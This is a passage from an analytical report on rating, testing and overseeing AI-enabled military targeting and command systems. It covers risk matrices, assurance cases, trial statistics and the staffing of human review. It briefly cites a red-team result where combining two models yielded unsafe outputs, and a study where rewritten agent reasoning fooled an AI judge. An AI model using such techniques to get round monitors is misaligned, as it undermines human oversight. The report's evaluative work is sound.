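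The software and the buildings are the same in every row. An analyst who wrongly assumes that two reviewers make independent mistakes can lower the hazard's rating from High to Medium, which moves the decision to accept the risk from the acquisition executive to the program manager.

The starting figure is also hard to check, because someone would have to recheck a sample of buildings to estimate how many have changed use. If the true figure were 1 in 2,000, even the risk in the first row would be only Serious.

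The rating also depends on whether the analyst measures probability per firing, per flight hour, per year or over an item's life, all of which the standard allows. At 1 in 2,000 per strike, a campaign of 1,000 strikes on buildings has about a 39% chance of hitting at least one such site. The hazard is therefore Remote and the risk Serious when measured per strike, but Frequent and High when measured per campaign.

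Teams that rate the risks of new AI systems have to rely heavily on judgement. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, rated the risks of software that would help crews direct air and missile defence. They drew partly on their own experience to invent three scenarios, one of which concerned crews who did not trust the software. Such ratings can help developers decide what to fix first, but they do not measure how often anything would go wrong.

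### Rating the safeguards instead

For their 2021 MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo, two serving officers supervised by Leveson, interviewed people who manage risk across the Pentagon. Some valued the risk matrix because everyone understands it and it directs senior officials to the largest risks. But the interviews showed that probability could be "entirely subjective", and that managers of experimental programmes without reliability data would have to make up the estimates.

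Gregorian and Yoo therefore replace probability with the effectiveness of the safeguards. Analysts use STPA to find the ways a loss could happen, then judge how well the programme has dealt with each one. The three types of safeguard are design changes, detection with a response, and training or procedures. The result still fits on a matrix that complies with MIL-STD-882E, so officials can use it without new acceptance rules. The thesis demonstrates two versions on a hypothetical future helicopter, one that rates individual scenarios and one that rates hazards.

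For the brigade, software that blocks strikes on any building nobody has checked within 30 days would be a design change, while a lecture on automation bias would be training. An official can check which of these a programme has, but cannot confirm a figure of 1 in 2 million. The 2012 standard ranks safeguards in a similar order and advises against relying on training and procedures alone when a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical.

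However, the risk can remain high even with a good safeguard. Suppose one error arises in 1 case in 10 and its safeguard stops 99% of such errors. A second error arises once in 100,000 cases and its safeguard stops only half. The first will cause harm 200 times as often, yet a method that rates only the safeguards would make it look safer. The thesis's method is therefore most useful when nobody has a credible estimate of how often an error occurs. A programme that has such an estimate should use it together with the safeguard rating.

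### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its rules on dependable AI, in November 2024. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life. More serious risks go to more senior people. A team may therefore have to justify software that works reliably if nobody is clearly accountable for its results.

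British safety practice also applies the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test. Those responsible for a risk to life must add a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under the American standard, programmes should reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. The British test is harder to satisfy with a rating alone, because the official has to explain why another safeguard would not be worthwhile. But the test was developed to protect workers and the public, and it offers little guidance on civilians near a target abroad.

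Safety approval can become a formality, as Britain learned from a fatal accident. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it. The people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had a long service record. The armed forces afterwards made named senior officers personally accountable for risks to life.

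NATO's approach is more general. In 2021 the allies agreed six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles set neither a tolerable level of risk nor rules for who may accept it. The American standard also refers engineers to older NATO technical guidance on software for munitions. Each country still decides for itself which risks to accept, so in a coalition one country can accept a risk that falls on another country's troops.

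### Who bears the risk, and who has a say?

The two men in the Tornado that Patriot shot down were British, but Patriot belonged to the US Army. Under the American standard, the user representative speaks for the commands that will use the system or whose people it exposes to risk. This process represents an American brigade, but the standard provides no equivalent representative for an ally whose aircraft will fly overhead.

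Civilians near a target have even less influence. Change 1 brought them into the standard. According to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), the standard now defines civilian harm and directs programmes to include requirements for reducing it in their specifications and to pass those requirements on to subcontractors. But nobody has to agree on civilians' behalf before an official accepts a risk to them. Staff who specialise in protecting civilians could give that agreement, although press reports on Minab describe drastic cuts to such teams.

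Suppliers have also tried to influence which risks the military may take. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what the article calls unprecedented coercive actions. A supplier knows its model better than most buyers do, but it has no electoral mandate to set military policy, and elected officials can set limits only if they know how the military uses the model.

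### Accepting risk in a mission

An acquisition official accepts a risk for many units, often for years, without knowing where they will fight. The acceptance applies to a particular configuration of the system. If a supplier replaces the language model, someone has to establish whether the old acceptance still holds. The American standard requires a new acceptance if a change reveals a new hazard or a higher risk.

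A commander decides about a single mission and can weigh its risk against the danger of waiting. The 2021 thesis does not cover this decision and suggests that operational risk management, which Vasiliadis and Dokas later extended, may suit it better.

Suppose a launcher has fired on the brigade's troops and driven away. The recognition model finds a lorry nearby, and the commander thinks there is an 80% chance that it is the launcher. If it is not, three civilians are inside.

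- **Strike now:** 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 expected civilian deaths.
- **Wait 15 minutes for a drone:** If the lorry is the launcher, it can fire twice more. If each salvo kills 0.4 soldiers on average, the expected loss is 0.8 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.64 soldiers.

The two options look almost equal, assuming the drone will settle the question and the brigade can still hit the launcher afterwards. If the true chance is 70%, the expected deaths are 0.9 civilians from striking now and 0.56 soldiers from waiting. The commander's choice therefore depends on a confidence figure that may come mainly from the model.

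Not using a system can also be dangerous. If the brigade switched off the recognition model, it might not find the launcher at all. A commander can compare the risks of using and not using the model, but an acquisition official cannot do this for every future battle.

But the commander also needs to know what the acquisition official assumed. If that official accepted a Serious risk on the assumption that every strike would be checked against an independent source, a commander who drops that check under pressure is taking a larger risk than anyone approved. The headquarters therefore has to receive the conditions of the acceptance along with the software.

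### What the law does not let a commander accept

The law of war distinguishes between a soldier's death and a civilian's, which the calculation treats as interchangeable. The main treaty rule, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

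Unlike Britain, the United States is not a party to the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The Pentagon's 2023 revision of its law of war manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

These duties limit which risks a commander may accept. If the drone is free and the troops can take cover, the commander must use the drone before striking the lorry, even if the calculation slightly favours striking now. An acquisition official's signature does not change this, because the official accepted a risk in the equipment and did not verify any target.

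However, the law does not set an error rate. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations, and a reasonable mistake made in good faith is not automatically unlawful. A commander under fire can lawfully act on less information than one planning a strike for next week.

AI may change which checks are feasible before a strike. If software cuts preparation from three hours to ten minutes, the staff could use some of the saved time to look for a recent photograph of the target. If they use all of it to attack more targets, they will find it harder to argue that they had no time to check.

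### US policy in 2026

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. According to DoD ManTech, the revision kept the original aim that people should apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force. It also clarified which weapons need an extra review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

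It is unclear how much this review has restrained anyone. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of it for urgent military need. Breaking Defense quoted a statement implying that no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or that any that did had received a waiver, though later statements were more ambiguous. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

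On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline was 3 September, so some details of the 2023 rules may no longer apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also requires an annual review, the first fixed review cycle the directive has had.

The memorandum calls for the update to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* quotes the memorandum as also asking departments to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI. A week after the signing, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how the Pentagon would protect American troops, allies and partners if the update shortened testing or reduced human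 judgement.

The directive covers weapons, so a decision aid can avoid the senior review if a person formally chooses each target. As the Pentagon describes it, for example, Agent Network falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would make it harder to avoid review by dividing the work among programs that each only advise, but it would also add a review to many systems that armed forces want quickly.

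The Pentagon has also reorganised the offices that buy and use such systems. In July Hegseth created a manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to senior leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Because the American rules assign the authority to accept risk by post, the Pentagon has to decide who inherits it in each reorganisation.

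### Does slow approval cost more lives than poor understanding?

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. The argument is strong for weapons that protect troops from drones. If a new one would save two soldiers a month, a six-month review would lead to 12 deaths that no accident report would include.

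*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy". A later memo is meant to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

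But the 12 lives count against the review only if the weapon works. If the review would have found a fault that later brings down a friendly helicopter with 15 people on board, skipping it kills more people than it saves. Officials cannot know this in advance, so they need some evidence before they decide.

Critics of rapid approval reasonably believe that officials often accept risks they do not understand. The managers in the 2021 thesis had to invent probabilities. DSIAC warned in 2024 that the Army was adopting AI and other new technology without detailed guidance while losing experienced staff's knowledge. But slowing approval would help only if someone used the extra time to investigate. The Nimrod safety case took years and still missed the fatal hazard.

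The case for speed is also weaker for targeting aids than for counter-drone weapons. Soldiers with no defence against drones face a known danger and benefit from the new weapon. A targeting aid's mistakes may kill civilians who gained nothing from its speed and had no say in the decision.

An official can approve a system for some uses and delay it for others. The American standard allows separate acceptances for particular events, such as a test or a first fielding. An official could let the brigade use its assistant for 30 days against launchers that radar has just tracked firing, but withhold approval for strikes on buildings until someone has checked a sample of the records. The troops would get help against the launchers at once. Until the check was done, the brigade would have to prepare strikes on buildings by hand, and some real barracks would stay in use for longer.

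## What can testing establish before such a system is fielded?

An official who approves the brigade's assistant for 30 days of use against launchers that radar has just tracked firing needs some reason to think it will work under those conditions. Test results alone are not enough. Somebody also has to explain why results from a test range should hold in a war, where the enemy adapts, officers have not slept and the software may be newer than the version tested.

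### The assurance case

An *assurance case* sets out that explanation as a structured argument linking evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers write assurance cases for aircraft, railways, cars and medical systems, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). They start with one broad claim and split it into narrower ones until evidence can support each one. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) offers standard wording for the broad claim, which is that within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies this structure to a computer model of British airspace and has the project team record the assumptions behind the claims.

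Richard and colleagues divide a case into the claims, the evidence, and the argument that connects them. For the brigade's assistant, part of a case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument that connects them |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant copies the launcher's position correctly from the radar. | 300 trials without an error | The trials were independent and resembled the war. |
| Officers notice when the assistant adds a statement that no source supports. | Planted errors in an exercise | The officers were as busy in the exercise as they will be under fire. |
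| The brigade is using the system that the testers examined. | Version records | Nothing else that affects its behaviour, such as its memory, has changed. |

A programme can fill in the first two columns and still have a poor case. The Nimrod's long service record, for example, was real evidence but a weak argument that the aircraft was safe. Richard and colleagues think the argument is also the weakest part of the case for agentic AI, because the evidence may be sound and the claim sensible without anyone having examined whether one supports the other.

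### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose the assistant makes no mistake in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1%. The rule of three, a shortcut for tests with no failures, gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials. A single failure would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

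Officials who accept risk often need much lower failure rates. Testers would need about 6,000 trials without a failure to support a rate of 1 in 2,000, and about 3 million to support the American standard's "Improbable" level, which is below 1 in a million.

Testers also seldom have 300 separate situations, and may instead write 30 scenarios and run each ten times. If the assistant misreads a certain kind of report, it will probably do so in most of the ten runs, so the later runs add less information than the first. Statisticians measure this similarity with a *within-group correlation*, which ranges from 0, when runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, to 1, when they all succeed or fail together.

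With a correlation of 0.3, testers divide the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, which is 3.7. The 300 trials give as much information as about 81 independent ones, so the limit on the failure rate rises to 3/81, or about 3.7%. The table applies the same correlation to other test plans in which no trial fails.

| Test plan | Total runs | Equivalent independent trials | Highest plausible failure rate |
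|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, once each | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 scenarios, 3 times each | 300 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 30 scenarios, 10 times each | 300 | 81 | 3.7% |
| 30 scenarios, 100 times each | 3,000 | 98 | 3.1% |

Running the same 30 scenarios ten times as often hardly helps. New scenarios help much more, but someone has to write each one and work out its correct answer.

The correlation is hard to estimate. If nothing failed, the results don't show whether failures cluster, so testers have to borrow a figure from earlier tests or assume a pessimistic one. At a correlation of 1, the 30 scenarios would be worth only 30 trials, and the limit would be 10%. Dependence is also a problem when a case combines different kinds of evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling results without considering whether they depend on each other, share a cause of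 failure or apply to different conditions.

### The review of 240 testing practices

These calculations assume that the system in service is the one the testers sampled. In August 2026 Richard and colleagues published a review of whether such assumptions hold for agents. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO defence bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice if the document showed what the practice examined, at which stage of the system's life, and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen people in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation or policy for 30 to 60 minutes each.

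They compared these practices with seven properties of agentic systems:

- The agent keeps a memory between sessions and between operators.
- It can change its priorities without an instruction.
- It can connect to more tools and databases after approval.
- It can take actions that nobody listed in advance.
- It chooses which sources to consult.
- Random variation builds up, because each step affects the next.
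- It delegates work to other agents, usually in ordinary language.

Richard and colleagues then inferred the assumptions behind each practice from its description. They identified eight assumptions in four groups and concluded that the seven properties weaken all eight.

| Group | What established tests assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe the relevant behaviour in advance. They can also specify the inputs, and the other systems to which this one connects. |
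| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same process. Results stay valid until somebody declares a change, and the system's objective stays fixed. |
| Composability | A part behaves in the whole system much as it did alone. |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it. |

#### Specifiability

Testers can't test every case, so they group cases that should produce the same kind of behaviour and test one from each group. In one of the review's scenarios, an agent tracks units across a theatre of war and recommends new tasks for them. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins, which would leave the attackers exposed. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester might group them together, test only the harmless one and pass both.

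The danger comes from how the agent combines units and data feeds, so a complete list of them would not solve the problem. The agent's choice of sources can also make test results hard to interpret. If testers add fog to a scenario and the agent switches to different sensors, they cannot easily tell whether the fog or the new sensors changed the result.

#### Stability

In another scenario, an agent maintains the map of ships and aircraft around a naval task group. When the watch changes, the relieving officer inherits an up-to-date map, but also the agent's earlier inferences, which look the same as its observations. Those inferences influence what the agent does, but they did not exist when testers examined it. The software version has not changed, so no rule requires a new test. The navy could keep the old results valid by freezing the agent's memory, but it would then lose the continuous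 picture it wanted the agent to provide.

An agent's objective can also shift. It may reorder its priorities correctly, in response to new intelligence, or wrongly, because it misunderstood the commander. The two cases can look identical from the outside, and Richard and colleagues found no accepted test that distinguishes them.

#### Composability

In the planning scenario, three subordinate agents work on supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan may be valid on its own, but the supply plan may place the troops east of a river on Tuesday while the strike plan places them west of it. Testing each agent separately could not reveal this conflict, because it appears only when another agent combines the plans. Staff officers used to discover such conflicts by talking to one another.

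Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two AI models, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a command system, so the figures do not apply to one, but it clearly shows that a combination of models can be less safe than each model alone. Testing the whole system is also difficult. In a study of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven had effects smaller than the normal variation between runs, so a few trials of the assembled system would not show whether the coordination helped.

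#### Supervisability

The agent that reassigns units produces recommendations at its own pace, and officers have the least time for each one when the fighting is heaviest. If officers approve nearly every recommendation, the agent may have become very good, or they may have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues recommend counting the rejections and recording the reasons for them. Planting errors among the recommendations would show more directly whether officers are still checking.

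The US Department of Defense's guidebook for tests during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), already lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the critical areas. But Richard and colleagues did not assess methods for testing supervisability. Testing it requires experiments with people, which their documents did not cover. It also requires a stable measure of how well the agent performs, because without one nobody can judge whether an officer trusts the agent the right amount.

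### Narrower claims that testing could support

Richard and colleagues found no documented methods that could support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for use in command and control". They propose ten narrower claims for the first three groups, and think testers could support them if the methods mature. Four of the ten concern a single agent's role, steps, limits and consistency.

| Claim | How testers could support it | Remaining difficulty |
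|---|---|---|
| The agent is acceptable for a stated role in stated conditions. | Sample scenarios from that range, as makers of self-driving cars do with weather, road types and speeds. | An enemy can force the battle outside the range. |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks right. | Examine each step, including the sources and tools that the agent chose. | Experts need a long time to mark thousands of steps. |
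| Software checks dangerous actions against fixed rules before they happen. | Prove or test that the check works. | A commander's intent is much vaguer than a rule. |
| Variation between runs stays within stated limits. | Run the same task many times from the same starting memory. | A good average can hide one very unstable task. |

Testers might save time on the second claim by having another AI model judge the steps. However, in one study that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to pick out runs for people to examine, not to certify a system.

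The other six claims concern finding the cause when behaviour changes, correcting false information everywhere it has spread, and understanding groups of agents. For example, testers can replay a recorded task with one item of memory altered and see whether the agent acts differently. They can also put a known error into a message between two agents and track who catches it. To choose which messages to tamper with, they can use the control structure that analysts draw for STPA, a hazard analysis method.

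A narrow claim is easier to support partly because it covers fewer situations. The brigade's testers might show that the assistant, with three named databases and an empty memory, handles radar-tracked launchers correctly at least 99% of the time. That result would not justify using it on a parked lorry, or using it once its memory holds a month of notes. A commander who hears only that the assistant "passed its tests" will not know about these limits.

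### Why the decision to field needs renewing

Some of the missing evidence can come only from service, because the agent doesn't build up its memory or meet the enemy until it is fielded. Richard and colleagues therefore call the decision to field "a continuing act". An approval would state the conditions under which its evidence expires and name someone to deal with the remaining uncertainty. They take the idea from fields that already supervise changing systems. For instance, nuclear plants undergo periodic safety reviews, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers get advance approval for a limited range of changes.

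One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the system as the testers approved it, and occasionally give it the same inputs as the working system. If the two start to disagree more often, the working system's accumulated memory has probably changed its behaviour.

The brigade's approval could then lapse after 30 days, or sooner if the supplier replaces the model, the assistant gains access to another database, or its answers differ too often from those of its frozen copy. The last condition is the hardest to define. Two copies of a language model will sometimes give different answers by chance, so testers first have to measure how often this normally happens. Richard and colleagues name the choice of such thresholds as a primary unresolved problem.

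Retesting after an update also takes time. If each trial with a real officer lasts 20 minutes, one test team needs 100 hours for 300 trials, or just over four days without a break. The Pentagon adopted a new version of Gemini in less time than that, so matching its pace would require more test teams or a good argument that a shorter test covers everything the update could have affected.

### How strong is the review's evidence?

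Richard and colleagues read only public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and formal documents tend to leave out what experienced test crews do in practice. Most of the literature predates the use of agents. The researchers also chose their interviewees through personal contacts.

The review includes no original tests. Its conclusion that testing methods suit agents poorly is inferred from descriptions of both, and many of the remedies it discusses come from preprints and have not been tried in a military headquarters. The review gives good reasons to doubt that test results will carry over to an agent in service, but it does not estimate how often they fail to or assess any particular system.

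Human staffs have most of the seven properties too. They remember, choose their own sources, delegate, and sometimes misread the commander's intent. Armies cannot specify a staff's behaviour in advance either, yet they send staffs to war after a series of exercises. This is a fair argument against forbidding agents until testers can specify them completely. The comparison is less reassuring about errors, because commanders have long experience of how officers go wrong, and a hundred copies of a model might all make the same mistake at once, unlike a hundred officers.

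### Learning through staged use

Armies learn what a staff can do by giving it progressively harder tasks, and the Pentagon wants to assess software in a similar way. Its independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), accepts part of this reasoning. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E concedes that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible" and plans to collect data from early releases in operational use. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended repeated rounds of testing, with testers involved in acquisition strategies and users giving continual feedback.

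The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 goes further, calling for "continuous field experimentation" with feedback "within days not years", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). It sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. It also aims to eliminate obstacles, including some in testing and certification. Richard and colleagues also recommend staged fielding, but they and the strategy differ on how much evidence should come before the first stage and whether anyone can halt the next one.

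#### What the Army's exercises found

The best public evidence comes from the US Army's work on NGC2. Soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division first used successive versions of the system in five events called Ivy Sting. Each cycle was meant to allow three weeks for development, followed by field use and feedback while work on the next version was already under way, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). The Army then held a full division exercise, which the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* describes as a way to reduce risk before the main test. The main test took place in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, lasted ten days and involved about 10,000 soldiers.

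DefenseScoop reporters watched four days of the testing. Soldiers liked the live tracking of friendly positions and some of the AI applications, according to *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). But equipment overheated, connections dropped fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data that soldiers needed. Some soldiers kept antennas working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Officials said that inferior hardware and redundant applications might be dropped.

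The cycle also addressed some security problems. In September 2025, an internal Army memo found "critical deficiencies" in the prototype's basic security. The Army later said it had mitigated several of the risks (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). In tests the following summer, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026).

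Staged use can reveal faults that soldiers notice and report, such as an antenna that overheats and stops working. A summary can omit a village and still sound confident, and an exercise will reveal the omission only if someone compares the summary with the truth. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) credits NGC2 with letting soldiers engage more targets in less time, but gives no error rates for its AI applications.

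Operational experience supports this. The Air Force repaired its planning tool quickly during the Kabul evacuation because everyone could see that it was failing, but Palantir changed Maven only after the strike on the school in Minab.

#### How much evidence does use produce?

Field use adds to the statistics only if someone checks the results. If the brigade's assistant makes 20 proposals a day for 30 days, and staff later confirm that all 600 were right, the failure rate is probably below 0.5%. If they check only one in ten and find no errors, the rate is probably below 5%. Both figures are optimistic, because proposals from one stretch of front against one enemy are not independent.

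Frequent updates make it harder to show that errors are rare. On a three-week cycle, each version would make 420 proposals before the next one replaced it. Even if staff checked every proposal and found no errors, they could not show an error rate below about 0.7% for any version, unless they could also argue that results from earlier versions still applied. A faster cycle fixes known faults sooner but leaves less time to discover unknown ones. That trade-off is worthwhile for overheating radios but may not be for a targeting aid whose rare errors kill people.

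The Pentagon has also cut some of the staff needed for this checking. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered DOT&E to reduce its workforce and drop functions the law does not require (GAO, 2026). By February 2026 DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of the programmes that use a faster route to the field (Military Times, 2026). The Army plans to expand NGC2 with incomplete information on schedule and cost (GAO, *Army Modernization*, 2026).

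The order of the stages also matters. The brigade could first run the assistant alongside the staff without showing them its lists, then compare the two, so that its mistakes would do no harm. It could then use the assistant against launchers that radar has tracked, and only later for buildings. Before each stage, someone would have to write down which results would prevent the next. General Christopher LaNeve told reporters that the Army would "walk away" from equipment that did not perform as promised, but that is harder to do with software a whole corps has come to depend on than with a radio.

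## Which safeguards reduce the risk in operation, and what do they cost?

Once a corps depends on its software, it cannot stop work whenever someone finds a fault, so it needs safeguards that limit the harm while work continues. These safeguards all take time or people away from other tasks, and several can fail together because they rely on the same data.

### Limits set before a mission

A commander can restrict a system before it starts work. For example, the brigade might let its assistant propose as targets only launchers that radar has tracked firing, inside a marked area and until 18:00. Such limits mainly address the hazards of a live approval to fire on a protected site and of an approval that exceeds the brigade's authority.

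Setting limits in advance is a form of *prior control*, a term used in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023). It gives people time to think about a moral problem before it arises, but the earlier they decide, the less they know about the situation. For example, a commander who marks the area at noon cannot know that a family will shelter there at four.

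The main burden of these safeguards is finding out who is in the area. A 2022 Pentagon strategy called for real-time maps of where civilians were and a thorough analysis of the risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended that programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians over the following year. Their judgement is plausible, but it is not a measurement.

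Limits also fail when the data behind them are wrong. Maven's map outlines schools and hospitals as no-strike areas, but only those on record.

### Sources and uncertainty on the screen

A target list that shows the source, date and certainty of each statement makes it harder to mistake an inference for an observation. If an officer spends 20 extra seconds per target reading these details, 1,000 targets add about five and a half hours of work, which is little compared with what most other safeguards add.

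The labels do no good if officers stop reading them. They can also make a false record more convincing by naming an official source beside it. Since being changed after the strike on Minab, Maven also flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. But it cannot correct the official databases, so an analyst who consults the same record outside Maven could repeat the mistake.

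#### Do training and better displays work?

There is little direct evidence about which safeguards reduce the risk in operation. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) calls for training that would stop operators from trusting AI too much or too little, but gives no figures for the training's effect. The West Point cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, but the experiment could not separate the effect of their training from the effects of other differences between the groups.

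*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's trust in a robot depended mostly on how well it performed, and less on the people or their surroundings. If the same is true of targeting software, officers will come to trust software that usually works, and a lecture on automation bias may do little to change that.

An army could test fairly cheaply whether a new display helps officers catch errors. It could randomly assign officers to the old target list or to a new one that shows sources and dates, with 100 errors planted in each. If officers caught 40 errors with the old list and 60 with the new one, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, unless a few unusually good or bad officers accounted for most of it. The same test would work for a training course.

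### Independent checks

An independent check can catch errors that the software and the first reviewer share. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes the usual American procedure. Reviewers check each target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they notice an anomaly, they ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. Nobody has established whether they asked for this comparison at Minab.

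This procedure is weak because the image comparison starts only after a reviewer becomes suspicious. According to Just Security, officers reportedly produced the Minab coordinates from old data without checking recent images, although the building looked like a school and the school had been online for years.

A headquarters could instead run an automatic check on every target and have people investigate only those it flags. The Decoder mentions comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps as one option. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have changed to civilian use, and the check flags 8 of them but also wrongly flags 99 (10%) of the other 990. At half an hour per target, analysts would need about 54 hours to investigate the 107 flagged targets, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000, but they would miss the two civilian targets that the check didn't flag.

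Public maps can be wrong too, and an enemy could label a barracks as a clinic to protect it. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a target, but the decision should not rest on the map alone.

A second opinion from the same model is a weak check. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for the loss of varied judgement when everyone relies on the same models. They argue that people with different ways of thinking notice things the models miss. If they are right, the brigade should have some analysts form a view of a target before they see the software's. This takes longer, and those analysts will sometimes be wrong when the software is right.

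### Human approval

A person who must approve each strike can stop any mistake they recognise. Reviewing takes time, though, and the time available for each target depends on the pace of the war. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before Maven. At that rate, a single reviewer working without a break would have had about 86 seconds per target.

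Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Maven that reports an even faster pace of 5,000 targets in a day. The table shows how many reviewers would have to be on duty at all hours to give each target ten minutes.

| Pace | Targets a day | Time per target for one reviewer | Reviewers needed for ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Maven | 100 | 14 minutes | 1 |
| Average over 38 days of the war | 342 | 4 minutes | 3 |
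| First day of the war | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 7 |
| Fastest reported | 5,000 | 17 seconds | 35 |

Spending ten minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 hours of work, or seven reviewers working around the clock. With eight-hour shifts, that means 21 people, and more to cover illness and days off. This is a small number for a country at war, so the pace of the first day did not rule out a ten-minute review if commanders were willing to staff it.

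These figures measure how much capacity a headquarters needs, not how long anyone looked at a target. Semafor's sources thought the Minab compound had probably come from a list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers also examine, so some of the review could have taken place long before the war. Staff have much less time to review a launcher that appears during a battle. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

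#### More reviewers do not make the checks independent

When seven reviewers divide 1,000 targets among themselves, each target gets only one check. If 10 of the targets come from old records and the reviewers see only those records, all 10 will pass. The headquarters could assign two reviewers to every target, which would double the work to 333 hours and require 14 reviewers on duty, but the same 10 would pass because the second reviewer would see the same records.

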